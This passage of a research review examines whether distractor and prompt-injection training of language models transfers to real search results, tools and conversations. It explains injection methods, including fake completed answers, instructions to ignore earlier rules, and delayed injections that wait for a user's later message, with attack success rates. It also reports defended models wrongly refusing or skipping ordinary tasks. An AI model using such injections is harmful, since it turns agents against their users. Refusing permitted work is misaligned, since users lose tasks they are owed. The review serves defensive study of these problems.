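Early work on this kind of training, in 2024, focused on the mix of passages. RetRobust combined top-ranked, low-ranked and random passages. RAFT trained models for a specific subject area, varying the proportion of distracting documents. RAAT, an adaptive adversarial method, penalised the difference between a model's results with the best and the worst retrieved text.

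Jin and colleagues used longer lists of passages that a retriever had actually returned. They trained models either just to give the right answer or to identify the relevant passages before answering. They report substantial gains from both methods, but they used such passages in both training and testing, so the gains don't show that training on synthetic distractors helps with real search results.

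*Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared several choices of training passage. Every model was tested on the top five passages a retriever found in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives exact match, the percentage of answers that match the reference answer word for word, averaged over four question sets. IRM is a method that penalises uneven performance across different kinds of retrieved text.

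| Training passages or method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.2 | 34.8 |
| A passage retrieved for a different question | 39.8 | 45.9 |
| A random pick from the question's own results | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| The top result | 41.7 | 49.2 |
| The passage with the answer, if retrieved | 39.3 | 46.0 |
| RetRobust | 40.7 | 47.8 |
| RAAT | 40.6 | 44.3 |
| IRM | 46.7 | 46.9 |

Training Llama 3 8B with unrelated passages raised its exact match score by 11 points, and training with the top search result raised it by 14. Much of the improvement probably came from learning to give short answers in the expected form, so the 11-point gain is weak evidence that training with irrelevant text helps with real search results. Llama 2's score of 2.2 before training is hard to explain otherwise. The 3-point advantage of training with the top result over unrelated passages is more informative.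 Training with the passage containing the answer also did worse than training with the top result, perhaps because it gave the model little practice with failed searches.

Tu and colleagues tested models on damaged search results. They retrieved five Wikipedia passages per question and replaced some or all of them with low-ranked, random or false passages. They made the false passages by using Llama 3.2 3B to generate a wrong answer and rewrite the original text to support it. Their training method, RbFT, teaches a model both to answer from the damaged results and to label each passage as helpful or as one of the three kinds of damage. The table gives average exact match on three question sets, with the search results either untouched or entirely replaced by a mixture of the three kinds.

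| Training | Llama 3.2 3B, untouched | Llama 3.2 3B, all replaced | Qwen2.5 3B, untouched | Qwen2.5 3B, all replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.4 | 41.8 | 11.0 |
| Answering from damaged results | 42.7 | 29.5 | 41.5 | 21.2 |
| Labelling damage, and answering from untouched results | 49.7 | 25.7 | 45.5 | 19.5 |
| Both RbFT tasks | 48.4 | 31.9 | 45.4 | 24.0 |

Training a model to answer from damaged search results is the simplest form of distractor-augmented fine-tuning. It raised Llama's score by 18 points on fully damaged results (level 1) but lowered it by 1 point on untouched results (level 4). The pattern was the same for Qwen. This failure to carry over to ordinary search results is probably the clearest negative result for this kind of training.

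Adding the labelling task changed the outcome, and the full method improved both scores. However, labelling may not explain all of the improvement, because the model trained on it also practised answering from untouched results, and the study has no model given only that practice. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that practice on real search results could account for much of the improvement.

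Before RbFT, Llama scored 9.0 when all five passages were false and 16.9 when all five were low-ranked search results. After RbFT it scored 33.8 and 31.1, so the false passages now did less harm than the search results. The false passages may still have contained useful true details. The trained model may also have learned to recognise text rewritten by Llama 3.2 3B, which wrote the false passages for both training and testing. If so, that protection might not extend to false pages written by people.

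### Planted distractors for a search agent

A model that runs its own searches can respond to a bad result by searching again. Tao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAGShaper*, built training data to teach this. A program starts from a Wikipedia subject, follows related facts and writes four kinds of misleading document along the way:

- a near-double with the wrong date or version;
- a false shortcut that skips a step in the reasoning;
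- a fragment that gives only part of the answer;
- an opinion that contradicts the facts.

The program then writes a question that requires the facts it has collected. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, tries to answer it by searching and is not told that some of the results are planted. Two planted documents appear in the results of its first search and may appear again later. Tao and colleagues kept the runs that reached the right answer and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to imitate about 4,500 of them.

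The agent trained with distractors averaged 48.8 exact match on four question sets, compared with 33.8 when the researchers left the distractors out. The test clutter appears to have been natural, since the paper describes no planted documents in the tests, and for Natural Questions the agent searches all of Wikipedia. This puts the result at level 4. The 15-point gain is the largest on natural clutter among the studies in this section.

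The distractors may not account for all 15 points. Leaving them out also changed the training questions, because the program favours chains of facts with more documents, counting distractors, and writes its questions from those chains. The version without distractors was also a weak baseline, scoring 8.5 points below the 42.3 reached by training on the same number of examples from human-made question sets. Training with distractors beat that score by 6.5 points, although the human-made questions were simpler and needed fewer searches.

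F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, fell by only 8.2 points without the distractors, from 59.8 to 51.6. So part of the fall in exact match may come from differences in how the agent phrased its answers.

### Fewer distractors or harder ones?

In *RAG-RL*, Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025) found that a model learned more when some of its training examples had few distractors. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions that need facts from several passages, and rewarded it for correct answers, citations and formatting. One training set had the maximum number of distractors in every example. Another had the maximum in half its examples and at most one distractor in the rest. On MuSiQue, a demanding question set, the combined score for answers and citations was 25.6 before training, 46.2 after training on the first set and 54.5 after training on the second.

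This result may not contradict that of Amiraz and colleagues, because the two studies varied different things. Huang and colleagues changed the number of distractors, not how closely they resembled the evidence. A training set could well combine a few very close distractors in some examples with many distractors in others.

The conflict with GSM-DC is more direct, because that study also varied the number of distractors and found that the hardest set worked better than a mixture. The training method may explain the difference. In reinforcement learning, a model learns little from a question if all its attempts earn the same reward. Easy examples give it some early successes, and in RAG-RL the reward for citations rose faster with the mixed set. The order of the examples made almost no difference. A model that learns from worked solutions needs easy examples less, because every example shows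 it a correct answer.

All of this is at level 1. The distractors come from the same question sets in training and testing, and the necessary passages are always present, which no real search engine can guarantee. Huang and colleagues conclude that the gains extend only marginally beyond the training distribution. They also found that rewarding only correct formatting raised the MuSiQue score from 25.6 to 41.8 with the mixed set. This was more than half of the full improvement, which supports the suspicion that learning the expected form of an answer inflates gains elsewhere.

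Experiments on a related kind of training suggest why a mixture might help. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) trained models with solved examples in the context, mostly for translation but also for writing database queries and interpreting commands. When the examples were random, the models gradually lost the ability to use a closely related example. When the examples were always similar to the task, the models tended to do worse on tasks with no close match and became somewhat more likely to copy from the context without checking whether it applied.

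The remedy was to build contrast into the training contexts. Some contained random examples, some contained similar ones, and some contained one similar example among random ones. The resulting models did well or nearly well across the range of similarity.

By analogy, a model trained only with random passages might never learn to choose between two passages on the same topic, while one trained only with closely related passages might handle a failed search badly. But solved examples, unlike distractors, are meant to help the model, so these experiments don't reach any of the five levels of distractor transfer and don't show that the same mixture would work for search results.

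### Do stronger models need elaborate training?

Ding and colleagues argue that elaborate training matters less as models improve. The best of four ways of choosing training passages beat the worst by 14.65% on TriviaQA with Llama 2 7B, but by only 4.36% with Llama 3 8B. IRM shows the same trend. Averaged over four datasets, it scored 5 points higher than training on the top result with Llama 2 7B, but 2 points lower with Llama 3 8B.

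On average, the advantage of training on the top search result rather than an unrelated passage grew from 1.8 points with Llama 2 to 3.3 with Llama 3. The case against using realistic passages is therefore weaker than the case against complicated training objectives, which is fairly strong. These are level 4 tests on models that are now old. If the trend has continued, special objectives such as IRM probably add little to current models, but that is an extrapolation.

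Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, make nearly the opposite argument, that ordinary fine-tuning is badly suited to filtering out noise. Their reasoning concerns attention. For a token *i* looking back at a token *j*, fine-tuning changes the attention score from

*x*ᵢᵀ*W x*ⱼ to *x*ᵢᵀ*W x*ⱼ + *x*ᵢᵀΔ*W x*ⱼ

where the *x*'s are the tokens' vectors, *W* holds the original weights and Δ*W* is what training adds. To filter noise, the added term must be much lower for irrelevant tokens than for relevant ones. To leave the model's reasoning undisturbed, it must be almost the same for all the relevant tokens. If the tolerated relative error in attention is ε, Liu and colleagues show that the added terms for relevant tokens can differ by at most roughly

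ln(1 ÷ (1 − ε))

For an error of 5%, that is about 0.05. The paper argues that a single matrix Δ*W* can hardly meet both demands. Its solution passes the added term through a function that is steep near zero and then flattens, which separates relevant tokens sharply from irrelevant ones while treating most relevant tokens alike.

The theorem assumes that a fine-tuned model should keep the original attention pattern among relevant tokens. But the model might find a different pattern that works just as well, or use some attention heads to filter and others to reason. Liu and colleagues reply that filtering and reasoning use the same limited capacity, and that changing existing heads enough to separate the two tasks would make the model lose other abilities.

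Their own results suggest the limit is real but small. In a level 4 test with five retrieved passages per question, Llama 3.1 8B's average score rose from 24.7 to 40.7 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 42.9 with their method. Across the three models they tested, ordinary fine-tuning achieved 84% to 89% of the total gain. As in the other studies, some of that gain is probably general improvement at the task.

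A much simpler change, moving the question ahead of the passages, also raised the untrained Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions from 46.7% to 52.4% and GPT-4o's from 56.3% to 61.2%, though it made no difference for Qwen2.5 7B. A token can draw only on tokens before it, so when the question comes last, the model processes every passage without the question to guide it. Developers could try this reordering before any training.

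### Live and logged search results

The retrieval tests described here mostly use Wikipedia. Natural Questions contains real Google queries, but the researchers ran their own retrievers instead of using the pages Google returned. Wikipedia articles are edited and fairly consistent in style, while web results can also include advertising, copied text, outdated pages and pages written mainly to rank highly. Success on Wikipedia is therefore a mild form of level 4.

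MUDDLE is closer to ordinary web search results, because Luo and colleagues found many of its related documents by searching the web. But they removed documents that were off topic or might contain the answer, and they did not train any models.

For a stronger test, researchers could save the full search results for real queries, since live results change daily, and have people mark which passages support the answer. They could then test a model before and after training on synthetic distractors, each time with both the full results and only the supporting passages. A larger improvement on the full results would show that the model had become better at dealing with clutter, not just at answering questions.

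## Does injection training carry over to new tools, formats and conversations?

Judging relevance isn't enough to reject a planted instruction, but developers can also use the text's source. The software around a model usually tracks where each piece of text came from, so it can label a web page or tool output as untrusted before the model processes it. The best-documented form of injection training teaches the model to act on that label.

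### Trusted and untrusted messages

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes three related defences that developed this method in stages: StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign. StruQ contributed the format, which puts the developer's instructions in a system message, the user's request in a user message, and outside text in a separate type of message that Meta-SecAlign calls "input". The software marks the start and end of each message with reserved delimiters. A well-written library stops a message's contents from producing a real delimiter, so an attacker who controls a web page can't close the input message and open a user message.

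The attacker can still write text that looks like a new message. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the speaker by writing style, not by the tags around the text. The model therefore has to learn in training to rely on the delimiters even when the style suggests a different speaker. StruQ fine-tunes the model on inputs in this format that contain simulated injections, with the answer to the trusted request as the target.

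### A preferred answer and a rejected one

SecAlign keeps the format but trains on pairs of answers. Each training example starts with an instruction and some data to apply it to, both from Cleaned Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions. In one of the paper's examples, the instruction asks for a recipe and the data is the name of a dish. The program then adds a different Cleaned Alpaca instruction to the data, in this case a question about the history of yoga. The preferred answer is the recipe, and the rejected answer is the one about yoga.

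The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

loss = −log σ( β log [π(*y*₊ | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋ | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)] )

Here *x* is the input containing the injection, *y*₊ is the preferred answer and *y*₋ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it. Each ratio is the factor by which training has changed that answer's probability. The constant β, 0.1 here, scales the difference, and σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

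Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. In an invented example, training doubles the probability of the recipe and divides the probability of the yoga answer by 1,000, which lowers the loss to about 0.38. Doubling the probability of the recipe alone would lower it only to 0.66. Because the loss depends on the gap between the two answers, a model can reduce it mainly by learning what to avoid. The model may get no better at the user's task, and could even get worse.

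Meta-SecAlign's training data are very unlike an agent's work. The training set has 19,157 examples, each with one request and one answer. In nine tenths of them, the injection is an extra instruction next to the data. In the rest, a fake answer comes before the injected instruction, as if the model had already finished the user's task. The examples contain no tools or long sessions, and none of the injected instructions are harmful. Any protection the training gives an agent that handles email or bank transfers must therefore have transferred from these simple examples.

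### When the model ignores its own user

The original SecAlign always put the injection at the end of the data. When Chen and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.3 70B, the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded after this training, but that may be because the model did almost nothing.

The researchers attribute this partly to the same kind of shortcut that Jia and Liang found in 2017. The model had learned to ignore any instruction at the end of its input, whoever gave it. In one AgentDojo task, the system message lists several rules and the user then asks the agent to read a file about rent and adjust a payment. The trained model produced an empty reply because the user's request came last.

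Meta-SecAlign makes two changes. It puts about half of the injections at the start of the data, and it trains on the untrained model's own answers, where SecAlign used answers from text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model. The untrained model can supply these answers without being able to resist injections, because it writes the preferred answer from the clean input and the rejected answer from the injected instruction alone. The table shows the percentage of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed after each version of the training.

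| Source of the training answers | Injections always at the end | Injections at the start or end |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| The model itself | 15.5 | 84.5 |

Chen and colleagues credit the varied positions with a gain of 69 points, but varying the positions added that much only when the training answers came from the model itself. With answers from an outdated model, it added 9 points. The end-of-input shortcut was therefore only part of the problem, because a model trained on varied positions with those answers still failed at most tasks.

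Training on better answers from a different model, GPT-5, also worked less well than training on the model's own answers. With GPT-5's answers, the trained model completed 57.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, and 28.5% of attacks succeeded on InjecAgent, a set of about 1,000 simulated tool calls. With its own answers, only 0.5% of those attacks succeeded. Chen and colleagues think that training on unfamiliar answers goes into teaching the model another writer's style. But Zhang and colleagues got good results by training models to imitate stronger ones, mostly with supervised fine-tuning, so the best source of answers may depend on the training method.

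Injections in training appeared only at the start and end of the data. To test other positions, the researchers used 11,000 news articles, into each of which Claude Opus 4.6 had inserted two to ten injections worded to fit the surrounding text. Attacks succeeded 52.9% of the time against the original Llama 3.3 70B and 0.0% of the time against the trained version. The protection therefore carried over completely at level 2 (changed wording or position).

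### From general instructions to agents

The table below shows how well the training carried over to other tests for four models. AlpacaFarm and SEP are instruction tests, in which a model applies a request to a piece of data, much as in training. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test agents that use tools. Each cell gives the percentage before and after Meta-SecAlign training. The last column is benign utility, and the others are attack success rates.

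| Model | AlpacaFarm | SEP | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDojo benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 100 → 1.0 | 97.3 → 5.8 | 3.3 → 1.7 | 3.4 → 0.7 | 43.3 → 42.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100 → 0 | 98.9 → 6.4 | 22.9 → 2.3 | 26.7 → 2.2 | 89.7 → 87.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.7 → 0.5 | 99.7 → 4.0 | 53.8 → 0.5 | 14.7 → 1.9 | 59.8 → 84.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.0 → 3.4 | 96.2 → 5.4 | 1.0 → 0 | 4.9 → 1.2 | 56.7 → 54.6 |

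The AlpacaFarm and SEP results also show some transfer to a new attack strategy. The researchers tried six attacks on every item and counted a success if any of the six worked. Three of them tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, which no training example does. The low success rates after training therefore mean the models resisted this strategy too. Zhang and colleagues' puzzle study had no such evidence.

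The agent tests are at level 3 (another generator or task). Qwen3.6-27B is the most informative case because attacks on it often succeeded before training and its benign utility hardly changed. Training removed 94% of the successful attacks on SEP, 90% on InjecAgent and 92% on AgentDojo, so the relative reduction was nearly as large in sessions with tools as on single requests. The attack success rate fell only about a quarter as many points on AgentDojo as on SEP because only 26.7% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded before training.

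The results for the other models are weaker evidence for this conclusion because few attacks succeeded even before training. The untrained Qwen3-4B fell for 3.4% of the AgentDojo attacks, or roughly 32 of the 949 in the current version, and training reduced this to about 7 attacks. The starting rates were low partly because every AgentDojo run, before and after training, repeated the user's request after each tool output, which is itself a simple defence. Chen and colleagues report that results without the repetition support the same conclusion.

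Llama 3.3 70B's benign utility rose by 25 points after training, but this is little evidence of how it handles injections. The original model often failed to produce a usable tool call or kept repeating the same calls, and training removed both faults for reasons the researchers don't know. The other three models lost one or two points. On WASP, a test of web navigation, the trained Llama model completed 59.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 62.2%, a difference of one task out of 37.

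Of the injection results so far, these favour the general-skill view most strongly. A model that had learned only what the training injections look like should have failed on tool outputs, which contain far more text in different formats. But the agent tests use the same kind of label as the training, so the model may have learned only to ignore instructions in input messages, which is a narrower skill than understanding what the user wants.

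Commercial models show the opposite pattern. When Chen and colleagues put the SEP injections into the output of a dummy tool, 52.6% succeeded against GPT-5 and 74.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. On AgentDojo, only 0.2% and 2.3% of attacks succeeded against the same models. Their developers may have trained them mainly against harmful actions by agents, and this protection may not extend to a stray request for extra text. The commercial systems may also include hidden defences, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

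Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their trained models remain vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. They did not test injections that build on one another across several untrusted messages, and their method works only if the agent knows which text to trust. Later studies found failures related to both the length of a conversation and the labels that mark which text to trust.

### Instructions that wait

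Most injections in these tests are instructions to act immediately. With a delayed injection, the attacker tells the agent to wait for a later event, such as the user saying thank you. An agent that complies first finishes the user's task correctly and carries out the attacker's task only after the event, when the user may have stopped paying attention.

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, measured the effect of delaying an injection. They built 896 cases in AgentDojo, each pairing an immediate injection with a delayed one that had the same goal and was placed in the same document. In the first turn, the agent did an ordinary task that required reading the document. In the second, the user said something that met the delayed injection's condition. An attack counted as successful only if the agent made a real change with a tool.

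On average, models without added defences carried out 2.4% of the immediate injections and 16.5% of the delayed ones. One proprietary model refused the immediate injections outright but carried out 34.2% of the delayed ones. In small trials on nine commercial agents, with 30 attempts on each, delayed injections succeeded 43% to 83% of the time, while plain immediate ones succeeded at most 3% of the time.

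A model trained with SecAlign resisted all the immediate injections but carried out 11.8% of the delayed ones, always in the turn when the triggering event occurred. The protection had transferred well to new tools, but it did not fully transfer to later turns in the conversation. The training may still have helped against delayed injections, since an undefended Llama 3.1 70B carried out 26.1% of them. That comparison is rough because the two models may differ in more than their injection training.

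One possible reason is that each training example ends after a single answer, so two rules fit the examples equally well: never act on an instruction from an input message, or answer the user's current request and ignore any other instruction to respond now. A model that follows the second rule handles the document correctly in the first turn. In the second turn, the user's message meets the attacker's condition, and the model may treat the attacker's task as part of responding to the user. This explanation is untested, but training on conversations in which the awaited event occurs could test it.

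Szczepaniak and colleagues propose additional training for a detector, a separate program that screens documents before the agent reads them. In their test, 34.3% of delayed injections succeeded without a detector, and between 7.5% and 8.1% succeeded with existing detectors retrained on delayed injections. Their new detector, DeFuse, lowered the rate to 3.0% at a setting meant to flag 5% of harmless documents by mistake. Adding delayed injections to the training data helped a great deal, as expected under the third view.

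However, the same generator produced the delayed injections in DeFuse's training set and in this test, so the result is at level 1 (new items from the same generator). The harmless half of the training set was real emails from the energy company Enron, so the detector could have learned to tell old business email from generated text. The generator varies the wording to limit such cues, but Szczepaniak and colleagues acknowledge that DeFuse responds to surface form and that they haven't hardened it against an attacker who adapts. We also can't infer from these detector results how much further training would help the model itself.

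### Text that a user pastes

When a user pastes a supplier's email into a chat and asks for a summary, any instruction planted in the email arrives as part of the user's message. The software labels the whole message as trusted, so the model has to work out from the wording which part is the request and which part is the text to summarise.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that a model can get better at resisting injections from tools but worse at resisting malicious instructions in text that users paste into their prompts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results on every prompt injection evaluation in the card, but warns that the model is more likely than previous models to follow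 malicious instructions in one situation. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), this happens when the instructions are in text that a user pastes into their own prompt, and a later section of the card describes the change as a regression from Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The technology site looked for a figure for the size of the regression and found none.

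Citing the same card, Damianakis and Psounis also claim that training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early snapshots (versions saved during development) more likely to follow instructions in pasted text. Anthropic itself found the regression in the released model, but the claim about its cause in early snapshots comes from Damianakis and Psounis's account of the card.

If that account is right, training against one kind of injection made the model more vulnerable to another, an effect called negative transfer. The model may have learned to judge instructions by where they appear. When every injection in training is in a tool result and every genuine request is in a user message, a model can succeed by ignoring instructions in tool results and obeying those in user messages. The better it learns this rule, the more readily it will obey an instruction in an email pasted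 into a user message. Anthropic has not published enough about the training to test this explanation.

Adding more tool injections to the training set would not correct such a rule, however varied their wording or strategy. The set would also need user messages that contain planted instructions the user doesn't want the model to follow. Varying where injections appear may therefore matter as much as varying the attack strategy.

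In the meantime, developers can add the missing label. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists the problem among the behaviours developers may observe and recommends marking pasted text in user messages. This works only if the application or the user can identify which text came from elsewhere. An application could detect a paste, but some pasted text contains the user's own instructions.

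### Naming the instruction to carry out

StruQ and its successors assign authority by message type, so every instruction in a user message has the same standing. LLMON, a format from IBM Research, assigns authority to one instruction at a time (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*). The software puts each instruction, document and tool result into its own labelled block with a unique identifier. A separate execution block then names the instruction to carry out and the data to use. Text in any other block may be useful, but the model should not obey it. The delimiters are reserved tokens that ordinary text can't produce.

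To train the model to follow these references, the researchers start with a request and its correct answer, then add one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data, each in its own block. The execution block still names only the original request, and the correct answer stays the same. A model that chooses the first, last or most forcefully worded instruction will usually be wrong. This is ordinary distractor-augmented fine-tuning, except that the input states which text matters. The researchers made 133,000 variants with distractors from about 67,000 basic examples.

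Shbita and colleagues trained Granite models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and compared them with versions trained in an ordinary chat format. They used two published sets of static attacks. OPI puts injections into the data for traditional language tasks, and ASB puts them into an agent's tool outputs. The capability score averages results from six areas, including maths, code and tool use. All figures are percentages.

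| Model and format | OPI attack success | ASB attack success | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, chat format | 100.0 | 99.2 | 66.7 |
| 3B, LLMON | 0.1 | 5.6 | 66.7 |
| 8B, chat format | 96.3 | 52.8 | 74.2 |
| 8B, LLMON | 0.02 | 3.1 | 72.8 |

The reductions are very large, and the models lose little ability on average, although the 8B model's maths score fell from 84.1 to 79.6. As with Meta-SecAlign, the protection is stronger on plain language tasks than on the most similar test for agents. The models still followed 3% to 6% of the injections in tool outputs.

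These results are weak evidence that practice with ordinary distractors transfers to injections, because the models also trained on injections directly. The training data included 130,000 examples with a planted instruction, 80,000 of them in tool-use tasks. These examples contained nearly four times as many tokens as the variants with distractors. A final stage used about 1,000 preference pairs from situations in which a tool result contained text meant to redirect the model. To isolate the effect of the distractors, researchers would have to train one model on the competing instructions alone and test it on OPI and ASB.

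In principle, the format covers both delayed injections and pasted text. A delayed injection stays in a data block that no execution block names as an instruction, whatever the user says later. Pasted text would be just as harmless in its own data block. But a model may not follow the rule in situations missing from its training, as happened with SecAlign and delayed injections, and OPI and ASB test neither case. The software also has to put each piece of text in the right block. If it puts the supplier's email in the same block as the request for a summary, the execution block will name both as the instruction to carry out.

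## Do defended models judge relevance or react to wording?

The first two views disagree most directly about how a defended model (one trained to resist prompt injection) handles unfamiliar wording. If training taught the model to judge relevance, it should resist an injection however the attacker words it, and it should handle harmless text normally even when that text resembles an attack. If the model learned surface cues instead, it should obey injections that lack those cues and raise false alarms by refusing or skipping harmless text that has them.

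A defended model may raise a false alarm on harmless text because it reacts to a cue in the wording, or because training damaged its general ability. A damaged model will fail on harmless text of every kind, so a good test compares harmless text that has the cue with similar text that doesn't.

### Two harmless questions in one prompt

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* tests Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with StruQ and SecAlign training, for three possible cues: the position of a text, words common in attacks, and unfamiliar topics.

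To test the effect of position, the researchers put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked for answers to both. A model that judges relevance should therefore answer both. The table shows results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as percentages. "No answer" covers refusals, empty replies and any other reply from which the researchers couldn't extract an answer.

| Model | Training | First question, correct | First question, no answer | Second question, correct | Second question, no answer |
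|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 68.0 | 0.5 | 62.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 60.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 55.0 | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 45.5 | 2.7 | 48.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 29.9 | 2.4 | 19.1 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 30.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 89.6 |

According to the paper, the untrained models received each question separately, so the safest comparison is between a single trained model's results on the first and second questions. Those results differ greatly in all four cases.

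The Llama results are still hard to interpret because the prompt put the second question in the "input" message, which StruQ and SecAlign reserve for untrusted data. A model that skips a question there is doing roughly what it was trained to do, although the system message asked for both answers. The Mistral prompt put both questions in the same block, so the "input" label can't explain why the trained models skipped the second one 62% and 90% of the time. Those figures are good evidence that the models react to a question's position. They are also consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that the original SecAlign made an agent ignore its own user when the user's request came last.

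In a follow-up test, each prompt contained five questions. The untrained Mistral model kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

Position doesn't explain all of the damage. The trained Mistral models almost always answered the first question, but they got only about 30% of these questions right, compared with 45.5% for the untrained model. This lower accuracy looks more like a general loss of ability.

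### Words that sound like an attack

The second test used 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words that often appear in attacks. The researchers asked each model whether the prompt was an injection and compared the results with those on ordinary harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model wrongly flagged.

| Model | Training | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts with trigger words |
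|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 0.7 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 0.0 | 15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase in false refusals of up to 50%, comes from separate guard programs that screen prompts. The effect on the defended models was much smaller. On the prompts with trigger words, SecAlign raised Llama's false alarms from 8 prompts to 18 and lowered Mistral's from 3 to none. The two sets of prompts differ in more than the trigger words, and neither StruQ nor SecAlign trains a model to answer this question. So the test provides some evidence that the defended Llama reacts to the trigger words, and very little that the defended Mistral does.

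The evidence is better for the guards, because they were tested on the same prompts with and without the trigger words. ProtectAIv2 wrongly flagged 53.9% of the prompts with the words and 23.8% without them, so it was clearly reacting to the words. LakeraGuard's rate fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%, so something else in the prompts caused most of its false alarms.

The third test was meant to show that defended models do worse on topics missing from their training, but its result is not separate evidence of a third cue. It measured average accuracy on three sets of exam questions, and five of the six averages match those from the position test, where many of the errors came from skipped questions.

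### Agents that fail at the first step

An agent that raises a false alarm early in a task may never finish it. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, measured how often this happens. Both also worked on the surface-heuristics study, so this is not independent confirmation of it. They gave agents AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, each limited to ten steps, and added harmless but attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs. The figures are percentages of tasks.

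| Model | Training | Valid first action | Finished within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 94.8 | 85.6 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9 | 50.5 |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7 | 14.4 |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6 | 1.0 |

The agents with StruQ training mostly failed at the first step by producing malformed actions, while those with SecAlign training refused. In one example, the user asked for a quarterly report in a documents folder. The SecAlign agent replied that it couldn't access files, although its instructions listed the tools for doing so. The program running the agent treated such replies as errors and prompted the agent again, often until it reached the ten-step limit. Mistral with SecAlign reached that limit on 99% of tasks.

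General damage explains these failures better than shortcut learning, which is Li and Zhao's explanation, because at the first step the agent has not yet received any tool output with suspicious wording to react to. The way Li and Zhao trained their SecAlign models may explain the refusals. In the original SecAlign, the preferred answer completes the user's task, but in the example that Li and Zhao print, it says that a file seems to contain hostile instructions instead of listing the file's contents as the user wanted. A model trained on many such answers would learn to refuse.

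The completion figures may also be too high, because they probably count any task that the agent declared finished, even if the result was wrong. In every row, finished tasks and timeouts add up to 100%, which would mean that no agent ever finished with a wrong result. That is hard to believe of an 8-billion-parameter model, because Chen and colleagues found that the far larger Llama 3.3 70B completed only 59.8% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks.

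Meta-SecAlign, the revised version of SecAlign, did almost as well as the Llama model without defence training. In a separate run that labelled tool outputs as untrusted, it finished 89.7% of tasks and never refused, although about a quarter of the tasks had attack-like phrases in their tool outputs. This result favours the view that defended models judge relevance, because a model defended against injection should ignore a stray phrase and finish the task. Li and Zhao instead count the result as a weakness because the agent gave no warning about the phrases.

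### Results by type of attack

Li and Zhao also assembled 350 difficult prompts, of which 289 were hostile and 61 were harmless technical texts. The untrained Llama 3 8B refused 82.7% of the hostile prompts, the StruQ version 37.4% and the SecAlign version 26.7%. Much of the gap comes from how the prompts were selected, so these figures overstate any loss of safety from injection training. The researchers chose 160 of the 289 hostile prompts because an untrained model had refused them and a defended one had complied. Many of the prompts are also harmful requests from the user. StruQ and SecAlign give a model no practice in refusing such requests, because they teach it to follow the user and ignore everyone else.

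If defended models relied on attack-like words, their results should vary with the type of attack. The table shows the percentage of hostile prompts that got past each version of Llama 3 8B.

| Training | Indirect framing | Encoded text | Instruction override |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 14 | 18 |
| StruQ | 78 | 86 | 68 |
| SecAlign | 73 | 81 | 75 |

StruQ let through fewer prompts of the type most like its training attacks than of any other type, as expected if it reacts to wording, but the differences are modest. SecAlign's results vary no more across prompt types than the undefended model's.

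The sharp variation the paper reports is in Meta-SecAlign, which was tested on a different set of prompts. It let through 53.4% of direct harmful requests but only 2.8% of attempts to remove its restrictions. Li and Zhao see this as reliance on keywords. However, the test placed each hostile request in the untrusted message and had the user ask the model to process it, so a model could follow a direct request because the user had asked it to. The paper also gives no figures by category for the untrained model, so the difference may have existed before training.

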